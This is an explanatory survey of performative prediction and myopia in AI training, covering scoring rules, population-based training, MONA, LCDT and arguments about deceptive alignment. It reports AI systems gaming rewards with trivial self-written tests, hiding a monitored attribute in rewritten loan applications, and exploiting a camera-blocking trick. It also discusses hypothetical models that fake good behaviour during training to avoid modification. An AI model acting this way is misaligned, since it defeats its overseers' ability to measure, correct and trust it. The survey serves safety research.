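In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that the problem is general. They call a self-consistent forecast a *fixed point*. They prove that for any scoring rule that strictly favours the truth when forecasts have no influence, there are situations with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

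They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with a randomly chosen influence in each of 948 completed runs. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point.

A different scoring rule helps only in simple cases. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct rules that make the best forecast as accurate as desired. The penalty for an error then varies enormously from one probability to another, so a model trained on such a rule might predict poorly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan also found that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022).

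#### Retraining leads somewhere else

The newspaper may never discover that announcing 1 would improve its score. Suppose it announces 0.5 for a season, finds that 60 per cent of concerts sell out, and announces 0.6 for the next season. Then 66 per cent sell out. If it keeps updating this way, its forecasts rise to 0.66, then 0.696, and eventually settle at 0.75.

Each round of this procedure treats *q* as a fact about the data. With *q* held constant, the derivative of the expected error is

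$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\Big[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\Big] = 2(p-q)$$

This is zero at 0.75, so the forecast stops moving. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence would first substitute 0.3 + 0.6*p* for *q*, which simplifies the expected error to 0.3 − 0.2*p*². The derivative of this is −0.4*p*, or −0.3 at 0.75, so this forecaster would keep raising its forecast until it reached 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Neither procedure selects a forecast for its effect on the event.

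*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* points out that backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients in training, works backwards through the network's operations and leaves out anything an output causes in the outside world. If a model happened to improve its score through some outside effect, such as a hardware fault that altered the stored answer, training would be as likely to drop that behavior as to keep it. A trial-and-error method, which tries variations and keeps those that score well, would keep it.

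Honest forecasts can still do harm when they influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecasts affect whether a bank suffers a run, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under their formula, retraining leads from an initial forecast of 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and from 70 per cent to 90. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so the score does not favour the outcome in which the bank probably survives.

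### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored these possibilities in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story from October 2019. In the story, a company has built a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and its staff argue about whether the machine will manipulate the world.

An intern argues that several predictions may be self-consistent and that the machine will somehow have to choose among them. A mathematician answers that each update only moves the machine's outputs closer to what actually happened, unlike reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever earns the most reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people can profit by causing events they have bet on. Demski later wrote that he did not confidently endorse any character's view.

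The bank example shows how the intern and the mathematician can both be right. Retraining only corrects the forecast towards what happened, but the final forecast depends on the initial one. The economist's worry applies only if a process also rewards forecasters for events they helped bring about.

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which cites the parable, gives an example of drift without any such reward. A model forecasts share prices, and people secretly watch its forecasts. When it forecasts a rise, they buy and the price rises. When it forecasts a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises come true more often than its forecasts of falls, so it gradually stops forecasting falls.

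Every update in this example is an ordinary correction, so a system can drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts without steering. The post suggests either not acting on the forecasts in ways that affect the model's later data, or telling the model what people did, so that it could learn that their purchases raised the price.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training procedures lead learners to exploit their influence on the data. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Such a change can be desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of predicted collisions should make its own predictions false.

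They describe an incentive in three ways:

- It is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the concert example, the newspaper has an incentive to announce 1 because doing so would lower its error. Retraining hides this incentive, but an editor would reveal it by trying several announcement policies and keeping the most accurate. Even then, the newspaper wouldn't act on the incentive if the editor never tried high forecasts.

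A learner may fail to pursue an incentive only because it is too weak or has had too little training. To reduce this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

#### A supervised test

In the supervised test, a learner receives no input and makes two numerical predictions at each step, *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂. The true values come from normal distributions with mean zero:

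$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; 1)$$

The state *s* is either 0 or 1. It becomes 0 at the next step if *ŷ*₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are always 0 and 0.

Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for *y*₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. But it sets *s* to 0, which makes *y*₁ exactly 0 at the next step and removes an expected error of σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always does this reduces its total error per step from 2 to about 1.25. This is a simple case of steering, since the learner makes one prediction worse to make a later one easier.

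Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never act to make the future easier to predict. The gradient of the present loss contains no term for the next state, so the training updates don't reflect the incentive to do so.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains several learners in parallel and compares them every *T* steps (the interval). It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters and settings, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Copying the parameters allows it to select directly for a behaviour. In these tests, it compared the learners only by their performance on the last step of the interval.

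The loss function had not changed, but large populations now often failed the test. The population-based procedure compared whole learners by their performance, and those that had made their own task easier performed better.

#### A dilemma against one's past self

The other test is the prisoner's dilemma against past and future selves mentioned earlier. The reward at each step depends on the learner's present action and its previous one:

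| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more on the current step, whatever the learner did on the previous step. But a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½.

Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with reinforcement learning and a discount factor of zero, so each action gets credit only for the reward at the same step. A learner passes the test by defecting, because cooperation would show that it responds to the incentive to improve its own future.

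The learners passed without population-based training, but adding it often led them to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

Populations failed even at an interval of 1, where the procedure compares the learners after every step. This suggests that the failures don't occur only because the procedure looks further ahead than the learners do. It does look further ahead over longer intervals, such as ten steps, where a learner that cooperates on the ninth step does better on the tenth.

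Krueger and colleagues suggest that the procedure also exploits a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it usually starts from a better position. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½ and the procedure copies it. But at the next step, its earlier defection lowers its reward to −½, which is less than the cooperators earn. Selection by present reward can therefore favour cooperation even though cooperating never increases the present reward.

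They tested the two explanations separately. First they replaced population-based training with an outer learning procedure that maximised the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than 1, so a longer horizon is enough to cause it.

To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They used no outer procedure and again set the discount factor to zero. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But the learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives −½ when it defects and 0 when it cooperates.

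In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the 30 runs reported in the paper's appendix, only ten learners mostly cooperated. Cooperation required starting the learner with an artificial memory of one bad result from defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without that starting point, the learner always ended up defecting. The cooperation was not just a result of slow learning, because it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

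This Q-learner stores only a value estimate for each of the two actions. It cooperates because these estimates mix up the effects of its past and present actions. It has no representation of its next step, so it cannot be cooperating for the sake of a later reward. Behaviour that looks like an investment in the future can therefore come from a very simple system with no learned objective about the future.

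#### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call *context swapping*. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so a learner that improves one copy soon leaves it to another. Population-based training then no longer favours the learner that made the improvement.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain learners in both tests, and it stopped the Q-learners from mostly cooperating in every run. One exception was a population of ten with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

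The remedy did not work in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and its prediction determined which article appeared at the top. When a user saw an article, users of that type became more interested in its topic. Users shown articles that suited them also became more likely to return, so the audience changed over time.

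These effects were built into the simulation and occurred with every learner. But population-based training made the users' interests change faster and further, changed the mix of users faster, and made predictions more accurate sooner. The extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable learners responded to the incentive.

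Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the audiences of the site's copies become different over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

The simulation is crude, but a company runs a similar selection procedure by hand when it repeatedly keeps whichever recommender performs best with live users. If influencing the audience improves a recommender's results, the company may select for that influence even though every version trains on a myopic objective.

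### Training on text that models wrote

Language models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says that the argument for consequence-blindness partly breaks down in this case, and that the practical effects are unclear.

The concert formula also describes a simple version of this case. Suppose human writers choose "start" over "begin" 75 per cent of the time, and a model chooses it with probability *p*. If the model wrote 60 per cent of the next training set, the share of "start" in that set is

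$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6\,p = 0.3 + 0.6\,p$$

Training a new model on each successive set moves *p* towards 0.75, the human rate. A model that always wrote "start" would make the next set more predictable, but the gradient doesn't include that effect, because the text in a set already exists when a model trains on it, just as human text does.

This argument applies only to individual gradient updates. If developers compare several models, each on text it helped produce, and keep the one with the lowest loss, they reintroduce the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. They could do this unintentionally while choosing training settings.

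In the limiting case, a model predicts only its own output, so *q* equals *p* and every forecast is self-consistent. On average, training does not push the model in either direction, although its expected error would be lowest if it always wrote the same word. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that it is not at all clear what a model should output when it is predicting itself.

The post adds that models may encounter this problem even if developers remove model-written text from the training data. When a model continues its own text, it can drift away from anything a person would write. In the author's experience, larger models often recognise this and begin to treat the text as language model output.

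One commenter doubted that this would happen without prompting, because training penalises a false claim to be a language model unless the training text contains such claims. Another commenter had seen the same behaviour in a large model but was not allowed to share the outputs. The first asked for a reproducible demonstration. This route to self-prediction is therefore plausible, but the exchange offers only anecdotes as evidence.

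### Reinforcement learning on whole answers

Reinforcement learning on whole answers removes the protection of fixed data even within a single update, because the model writes the text that it trains on. In the simplest version, the contrast with ordinary text prediction is

$$\underbrace{\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})}_{\text{tokens from a fixed text}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{R\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})}_{\text{tokens the model wrote}}$$

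Here *s*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *s*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it, and *R* is the score for the whole answer. Both expressions make tokens more probable. On the right, however, the size of the change depends on *R*, which depends on everything that followed each token.

Developers usually want tokens to get credit for what followed them, for example when a model writes "Let me check that" halfway through a calculation and then catches a mistake. Giving credit this way is also trial-and-error learning in the sense discussed above, because the update reinforces whatever preceded a high score and requires no information about how it worked.

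The model usually has an incentive to get a good score, not to make the text easier to predict. It would have an incentive to write predictable text if *R* measured how well it predicted its own next tokens. When *R* comes from a person's rating, the corresponding danger is that the model influences the rating in a way the developers did not intend.

### Keeping reinforcement learning short-sighted

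In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to limit this danger without giving up reinforcement learning. They propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ to maximise the present reward plus expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

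$$\text{ordinary:}\quad r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA:}\quad r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The overseer bases approval on how useful an action is likely to be later, but must not wait to see what it leads to. A MONA agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

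Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which variables influence which to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has no incentive to control any beyond the present step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for that step, for instance by misleading the person who gives it.

In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the task well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made it trivial to write code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured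 reward and wrote much better code.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality affected how the simulated loans turned out, and a monitor checked for mentions of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in its rewritten version and use it for the decision, but the model trained with MONA did not.

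"Myopic" has a wider meaning in MONA than in next-token prediction. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so writing an entire set of tests can count as one step. The first token of that step still gets credit for what the later tokens achieve, so MONA restricts steering across steps but not within them.

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues recall a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. A human overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent wouldn't have learned it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose possible harms they considered limited.

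#### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection weakens if the overseer learns from results. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though optimization was still myopic. As in population-based training, information about an action's effects can re-enter through the procedure that selects the action.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how approval works in the simplest MONA environment, a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes towards a goal. The agent can block a camera with one box and then get credit twice. In data released by the original team, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this trick in 91.5 per cent of cases. The agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never used it and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

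Heath then replaced perfect approval with a learned version. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to the trick. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes their poor performance to too little training. An agent that has hardly learned to move boxes may avoid the trick only because it hasn't yet learned how to do it.

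Even perfect approval removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would create. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a model could still carry out a multi-step reward hack for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers had instilled in it.

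## Whether short-sighted training can produce long-term goals

In the maze with red doors, an agent that sought doors and one that sought red things earned the same reward in training. Two learned objectives might likewise differ only in how far into the future they extend. If both lead to the same outputs throughout training, the loss cannot favour the short-sighted one, so even a purely myopic training objective might produce a system with goals far beyond its present output.

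### Different goals with the same score

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power, Joe Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins in the next ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. If both goals lead it to collect the same coins in those ten minutes, both earn the same reward. Nothing that happens later affects the gradient, so training would not push the model from either goal towards the other.

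Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period within which training can directly reward or penalise the consequences of a model's actions. If training runs from January to July, this period cannot be longer than six months, but a goal the model learns can concern outcomes after that.

There is experimental evidence that a system can learn a different goal from the intended one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which designers rewarded a reinforcement learning agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The learned goal was wrong, but it did not reach further into the future than the training did.

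Carlsmith compares short-sighted training to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years from now. Some people nevertheless try to influence the world on that timescale. This shows that a selection process can produce minds that care about outcomes too distant to have affected selection. It provides little evidence about how often gradient descent would do the same to a text predictor.

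*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of system that a well-trained language model might be internally. It might minimise its loss on each prediction. It might be an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and would accept some bad predictions to make later ones easier. Or it might be an agent that wants power and predicts well only so that training will leave its goal unchanged.

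Under teacher forcing, an agent that cares about long-run accuracy could have exactly the same loss as one that cares only about the current prediction. The first agent would write "Rolls" to make the easily predicted "Royce" follow if that worked, but it gains nothing by doing so if it knows that the next word comes from a fixed text. Only an agent that wrongly believed it could influence the text would try this, and its loss would be higher. The training update might then correct that belief without changing the goal.

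Loss alone does not distinguish between short-term and long-term goals that produce identical outputs, but their outputs may differ. Carlsmith points out that a long-term goal might earn more reward, for instance if it is simpler and frees capacity for the task. It might also earn slightly less and survive anyway, because training does not remove every imperfection. A short-term goal could also perform better, since thinking about the distant future uses capacity that a predictor could spend on the next word.

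The same ambiguity exists over shorter spans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares systems that seek reward for a single action with systems that seek it for a whole episode, and describes their typical behaviour as the same. The difference matters because single-action seekers might be less likely to try to take over.

Even a goal about the present can motivate long-term planning. Carlsmith describes a model that wants nobody ever to edit the number recording its reward. This model would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, although it earned the reward for a moment's work.

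### Which goal is simplest

If two goals give the same loss, other tendencies of training might determine which one the model learns. Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions. "Collect coins" looks simpler than "collect coins before noon", because it leaves out the deadline. On this argument, long-term goals have an advantage even when training never rewards them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives reason to doubt that training on text prediction would produce long-term goals. Any predictor with a low loss needs a good model of the world, whatever its goal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore compare goals by how much more the network has to specify once it has that model. "Satisfy human preferences" would require a lot more, because the network has to pick out what human preferences are. "Minimise the prediction loss" should require almost nothing more, which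 would make it about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

This comparison matters for deceptive alignment. Suppose that early in training a model comes to value grammatical sentences instead of accurate predictions. It gives too little probability to the misspelling "recieve", which is common in real text, so its loss is higher than necessary. Training could correct this by making accuracy the model's goal, or by making the model care about future grammar as well. In the second case, a model that understood its situation would predict misspellings correctly during training to avoid being modified, then write grammatically afterwards.

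Both changes lower the loss. In Hubinger's earlier argument for deceptive alignment, training favors the second change when the intended goal is hard to specify and the model understands the world well before it acquires that goal. Predictive accuracy is easy to specify, so training is less likely to favor the second change. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider prediction the easiest case they know of for giving a system the goal its designers intended.

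One complication is that a predictor also has to specify what its predictions are about. The training text is like the view through a camera: people collected certain pages in a certain way, and the model must extend that procedure to cases it has never seen. It might, for example, predict whatever appears on particular websites between 2015 and 2022. A deceptive model can skip this specification and work out what the data will look like whenever it needs to. But it needs its own camera for its goal, so if its goal is to make paperclips, it must be able to count them in any world it might bring about.

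Which of the two cameras is simpler therefore matters a great deal, and Hubinger and his co-authors suggest collecting training data as simply as possible. They add that predicting text at first gives a model little incentive to learn about its own place in the world, which it would need to know to deceive. The per-token loss also does not directly reward the extra step of caring about the future. They expect the first of these protections to weaken, since a model that understands how people collected its data can predict the data better.

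These arguments have no experimental support. They rest on informal estimates of how long each goal's description would be inside a neural network, and Hubinger himself has said it is unclear what kind of complexity training penalises.

### Imitating a far-sighted person

People with long-term goals wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict. A base model that continues a company founder's memoir may describe her ten-year plan, but the plan is the founder's, not the model's. The same is true of a character's schemes when the model continues a novel.

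A predictor that imitates the founder estimates what she would do, including her mistakes. If she would probably expand too fast and run out of money, the predictor writes that she does. A system whose goal was the company's success would leave that mistake out. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds a second difference, which is that a myopic imitator would never give a person a simple plan just because someone following one is easier to imitate.

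The imitator may still produce harmful text. In the comments on his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), Hubinger agreed that a system whose objective is to imitate something deceptive will deceive. It can do so even if its own values are entirely short-sighted. A person who acts on the founder's plan brings about its distant consequences regardless of whose goals they were.

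The two kinds of system also might not stay separate. To predict people who plan, a model needs machinery that can plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that gradient descent could repurpose this machinery to serve a goal of the model's own, especially once developers add reinforcement learning. That would be a smaller change than building a planner from nothing. No experiment supports this conjecture either.

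### The button and the agent's predecessor

A system that really does value only the present might still act as if it valued the future. Xu and Hubinger's button, which gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode, shows how. An agent's reward depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did in the episode before:

| | Press | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refrained | 1 | 0 |
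| Predecessor pressed | −9 | −10 |

Pressing is better by one point in both rows, so an agent that cares only about the present episode seems certain to press. But if all the agents press, every agent except the first gets −9, which is worse than the 0 they would all get by refraining.

Xu and Hubinger suppose that successive agents reason in similar ways and know it. An agent may then take its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, which is known as *superrationality*. If it is certain that they chose alike, it expects 0 from refraining and −9 from pressing. It refrains without any concern for its successor, because refraining indicates that its own immediate reward will be higher.

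Certainty isn't necessary. Let *c* be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice as the agent. The agent expects 1 − 10*c* from pressing and −10(1 − *c*) from refraining, so refraining looks better when

$$-10(1-c) > 1 - 10c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c > 0.55$$

It is enough for the agent's choice to be a slightly better guide to its predecessor's than a coin toss. (At this point Xu and Hubinger's text has "press" where the argument needs "refrain", probably a leftover from an earlier version of the example.)

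Some rational agents would reject this reasoning. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action only by what the action causes. Pressing the button cannot change the predecessor's past choice, so the agent presses it.

#### Not knowing which step one is in

Not knowing which step it is at can have the same effect on an agent, even one that considers only what its action causes. In another version of the button, pressing gives 1 point to the agent that presses and takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. But an agent that assigns probability *q* to being past step 1,000 expects to gain 1 − 10*q* points by pressing, so it won't press if *q* is above 10 per cent.

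Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and deployment another 200, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at any step. The probability that it is in deployment is 200 out of 1,200, or about 17 per cent, so it refrains from pressing. If deployment lasted only 100 steps, the probability would be about 9 per cent, and the agent would press.

Xu and Hubinger also describe two selfish players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma where their actions have a 50 per cent chance of being swapped. Each player's expected payoff is then the average of what the two would normally get. Cooperating brings 1 point if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if not, while defecting brings 0.5 if the other player cooperates and −1 if not. Both players do best by cooperating, although neither cares about the other. An agent that can't tell training from deployment might be in a similar position and behave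 well in both, because it could be in the one where it would lose most by behaving badly.

In an even stranger case, one button ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, while another takes 1 point from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to choose the second button. But it might suspect that it is only a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. It could then defer to its predecessor to improve its own chance of existing.

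#### Whether training would permit this reasoning

These examples involve idealised agents and are not experiments. Krueger and colleagues ran the closest tests. Under plain reinforcement learning, their learners mostly defected against their past and future selves, although some Q-learners and selected populations cooperated.

According to Carlsmith, the usual result occurs because the update gives an agent no credit for whatever led to a good starting position. He is less sure about an agent that doesn't know whether its predecessor cooperated. A good start would bring it more reward than it expected, which might reinforce whatever it happened to do.

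If superrational reasoning leads a text predictor trained with teacher forcing to make a worse prediction, its loss rises and the update works against that reasoning. This correction ends when training does, and it doesn't affect reasoning that happens to lead to the accurate prediction. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thought that reinforcement learning would teach agents to defect in such dilemmas if they met similar ones in training, but was still worried about agents that are unsure of their position. The commenter expected training to do little or nothing to correct such agents, because their odd beliefs would usually lead to the same actions that earn reward.

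### Limiting how an agent decides

Xu and Hubinger suggest a "dumb decision theory" as a remedy. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself and would never wonder whether it was in a simulation. It would not keep bargains based on similar reasoning, and it would not modify itself to remove these limits.

Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last. In many situations a causal agent would do better if it reasoned differently, and an agent that notices this has a reason to rewrite itself. A commenter added that it isn't enough for an agent to always think it knows where it is, because it could be confident that it is in a simulation. The commenter doubted that anyone could control a system's beliefs so precisely, and guessed that doing so would be about as hard as aligning the system.

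*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* sets out the rule mentioned earlier, Lonely Causal Decision Theory, as a more exact proposal. It works in four steps:

1. The agent starts from a causal diagram of the world in which labels mark the decisions that agents make.
2. It follows every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones, and deletes the last link.
3. It fills each gap with a fixed prior guess about its own action, so the other decisions no longer depend on what it actually does.
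4. It chooses the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram.

In one test problem, an agent imitates a person many times in a row. If it gets every imitation wrong until the last, the person will copy the agent's final action, which guarantees a match. The payoffs make this worthwhile, so a causal agent steers the person by deliberately failing until the end. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does can affect the person, so it imitates as well as it can every time.

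Deception is another problem. In the simplest version, an agent goes through one training step and one deployment step and cannot tell them apart. Defecting earns 1 point in training, where an overseer catches the agent and stops it, and 4 points in deployment. Cooperating earns nothing. If the agent defects with probability *p* at each step, its expected total is *p* + 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 5/8, so under the best plan the agent sometimes gets through training undetected. An LCDT agent thinks its choice has no effect on the overseer, so it is indifferent in training and prefers to defect in deployment. Since it can't tell which step it is in, it always defects, and the overseer discovers its bad objective in time to act.

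#### What LCDT costs

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking will affect what the person does. For the same reason, if a person decides the agent's reward, the agent has no preference between any two answers.

The protection also depends on which parts of the agent's diagram are labelled as agents. If the diagram represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent, LCDT deletes no links and the agent can deceive that person freely. And LCDT doesn't rule out long-term plans that avoid other agents. An agent might start building a paperclip factory if it already expects to continue the work later.

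Joe Collman, a commenter, argued that the deleted links leave the agent with an incoherent picture of the world. If it burns somebody's kite, for example, it can be 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and still 80 per cent certain that its owner is flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the incoherence appears only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't affect what it learns. Collman replied that such an agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would still produce the same outputs.

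The LCDT proposal answers most of these objections by limiting the agent to simulating other reasoners without influencing anyone. The main candidate for what to simulate is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Three months later, Hubinger still regarded LCDT as proof that a suitable kind of myopia is possible, but thought the eventual solution would look different because a network would have to specify what counts as an agent. The evidence for LCDT consists of its answers to problems drawn as diagrams and does not include a trained network that follows the rule.

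### Whether far-reaching tasks need far-sighted systems

Even if a short-sighted system is possible, it might not be able to do anything important. In a 2021 post, Hubinger proposed building powerful systems that care only about their next action. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a useful system might have to design nanoscale machinery that works as intended for hours or days, which would require aiming the design at distant consequences. In his view, it would not matter that the system's parts were short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that transistors contain no models of the future.

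The pseudonymous TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law: if a system's plans reliably achieve particular distant results, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky endorsed the restatement. Another commenter, TurnTrout, illustrated it with the example of driving to a shop when one of two roads may be closed. A plan that always reaches the shop has to depend on which road is closed, and a plan for a harder goal has to account for many more obstacles.

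Hubinger agreed with all of this. He expected any competitive myopic agent to understand long-term reasoning completely. He wanted to limit its objective instead, so that it would concern the action itself, for example how closely it matches what HCH would do. Such an agent could think at length about distant effects to find the matching action, without preferring one effect to another. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the general tendency to seek power disappears when an objective concerns only an agent's actions and observations, though he didn't think this was sufficient by itself.

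The dispute is over whether a system can reason powerfully about consequences without coming to value some of them. The commenter dxu, arguing from what they took to be Yudkowsky's views, thought that deception is just planning applied to an overseer. An imitator good enough to copy the useful planning would therefore copy the deception too, and a worse one would copy neither. Hubinger replied that one could choose something honest to imitate. HCH, if honest, would still be worth imitating because running it directly would take far too much computation.

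Richard Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the planning anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce some other goal that only correlates with the intended one. His plan relied on tools that could check what kind of system training had produced, and on starting those checks before the system was capable of deception. This concession matters more for predictors than the rest of the thread, because Hubinger was otherwise defending the claim that a capable, short-sighted agent could exist, not that short-sighted training would produce one. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a trained system that settles either claim.

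#### Checking a plan instead of making it

Carlsmith gives a different reason to think that long-term tasks don't always need long-term goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. You can't work out how, but you can recognise a good next step when you see one. An AI system that cares only about your immediate rating of each suggestion could then do best by suggesting steps that lead to the money, so it would help with a long-term task without having a long-term goal.

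This depends on whether you can judge the steps. If the system can persuade you to approve bad ones, it has an incentive to do so. Even then, Carlsmith expects it to propose plans that look good but fail, rather than plans designed to give it power. He grants that some tasks may be too hard for people to check and that developers may be unable to ensure that a system cares only about the rating. Someone could also turn a powerful short-sighted system into a far-sighted one fairly easily.

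Developers can train for long-term results even when episodes are short. A company could reward a system today for decisions that its managers expect to raise profits next year. The system might learn to want the managers' approval, or it might learn to want the profits, which come long after the reward. Developers already do something similar when they train an assistant to refuse help with a bomb that would not explode for ten years. The overseer in MONA, who approves actions for their expected usefulness, could influence a system's values in the same way. Carlsmith thinks this kind of training makes goals beyond the episode more likely, but his argument is conceptual. It also applies more to assistants than to base models, because a per-token loss doesn't include anyone's estimate of what a prediction will lead to.

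## Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Two learned objectives can produce the same outputs throughout training, in which case the loss cannot favour one over the other. Unlike the training procedure, a researcher testing the finished model can choose the prompts, but she still sees only outputs. Any record of outputs could have come from either a myopic or a non-myopic mechanism.

### Two predictors of "a" and "an"

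Two predictors can give identical outputs even though only one of them anticipates later words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", one predictor infers the likely nouns, such as "accountant", and so gives "an" a probability of 0.9. Another has learned to assign 0.9 directly from the words "financial records", without representing any upcoming noun.

Bayes' rule shows how far a record of outputs *D* should change the researcher's mind about two rival accounts, *H*₁ and *H*₂:

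$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

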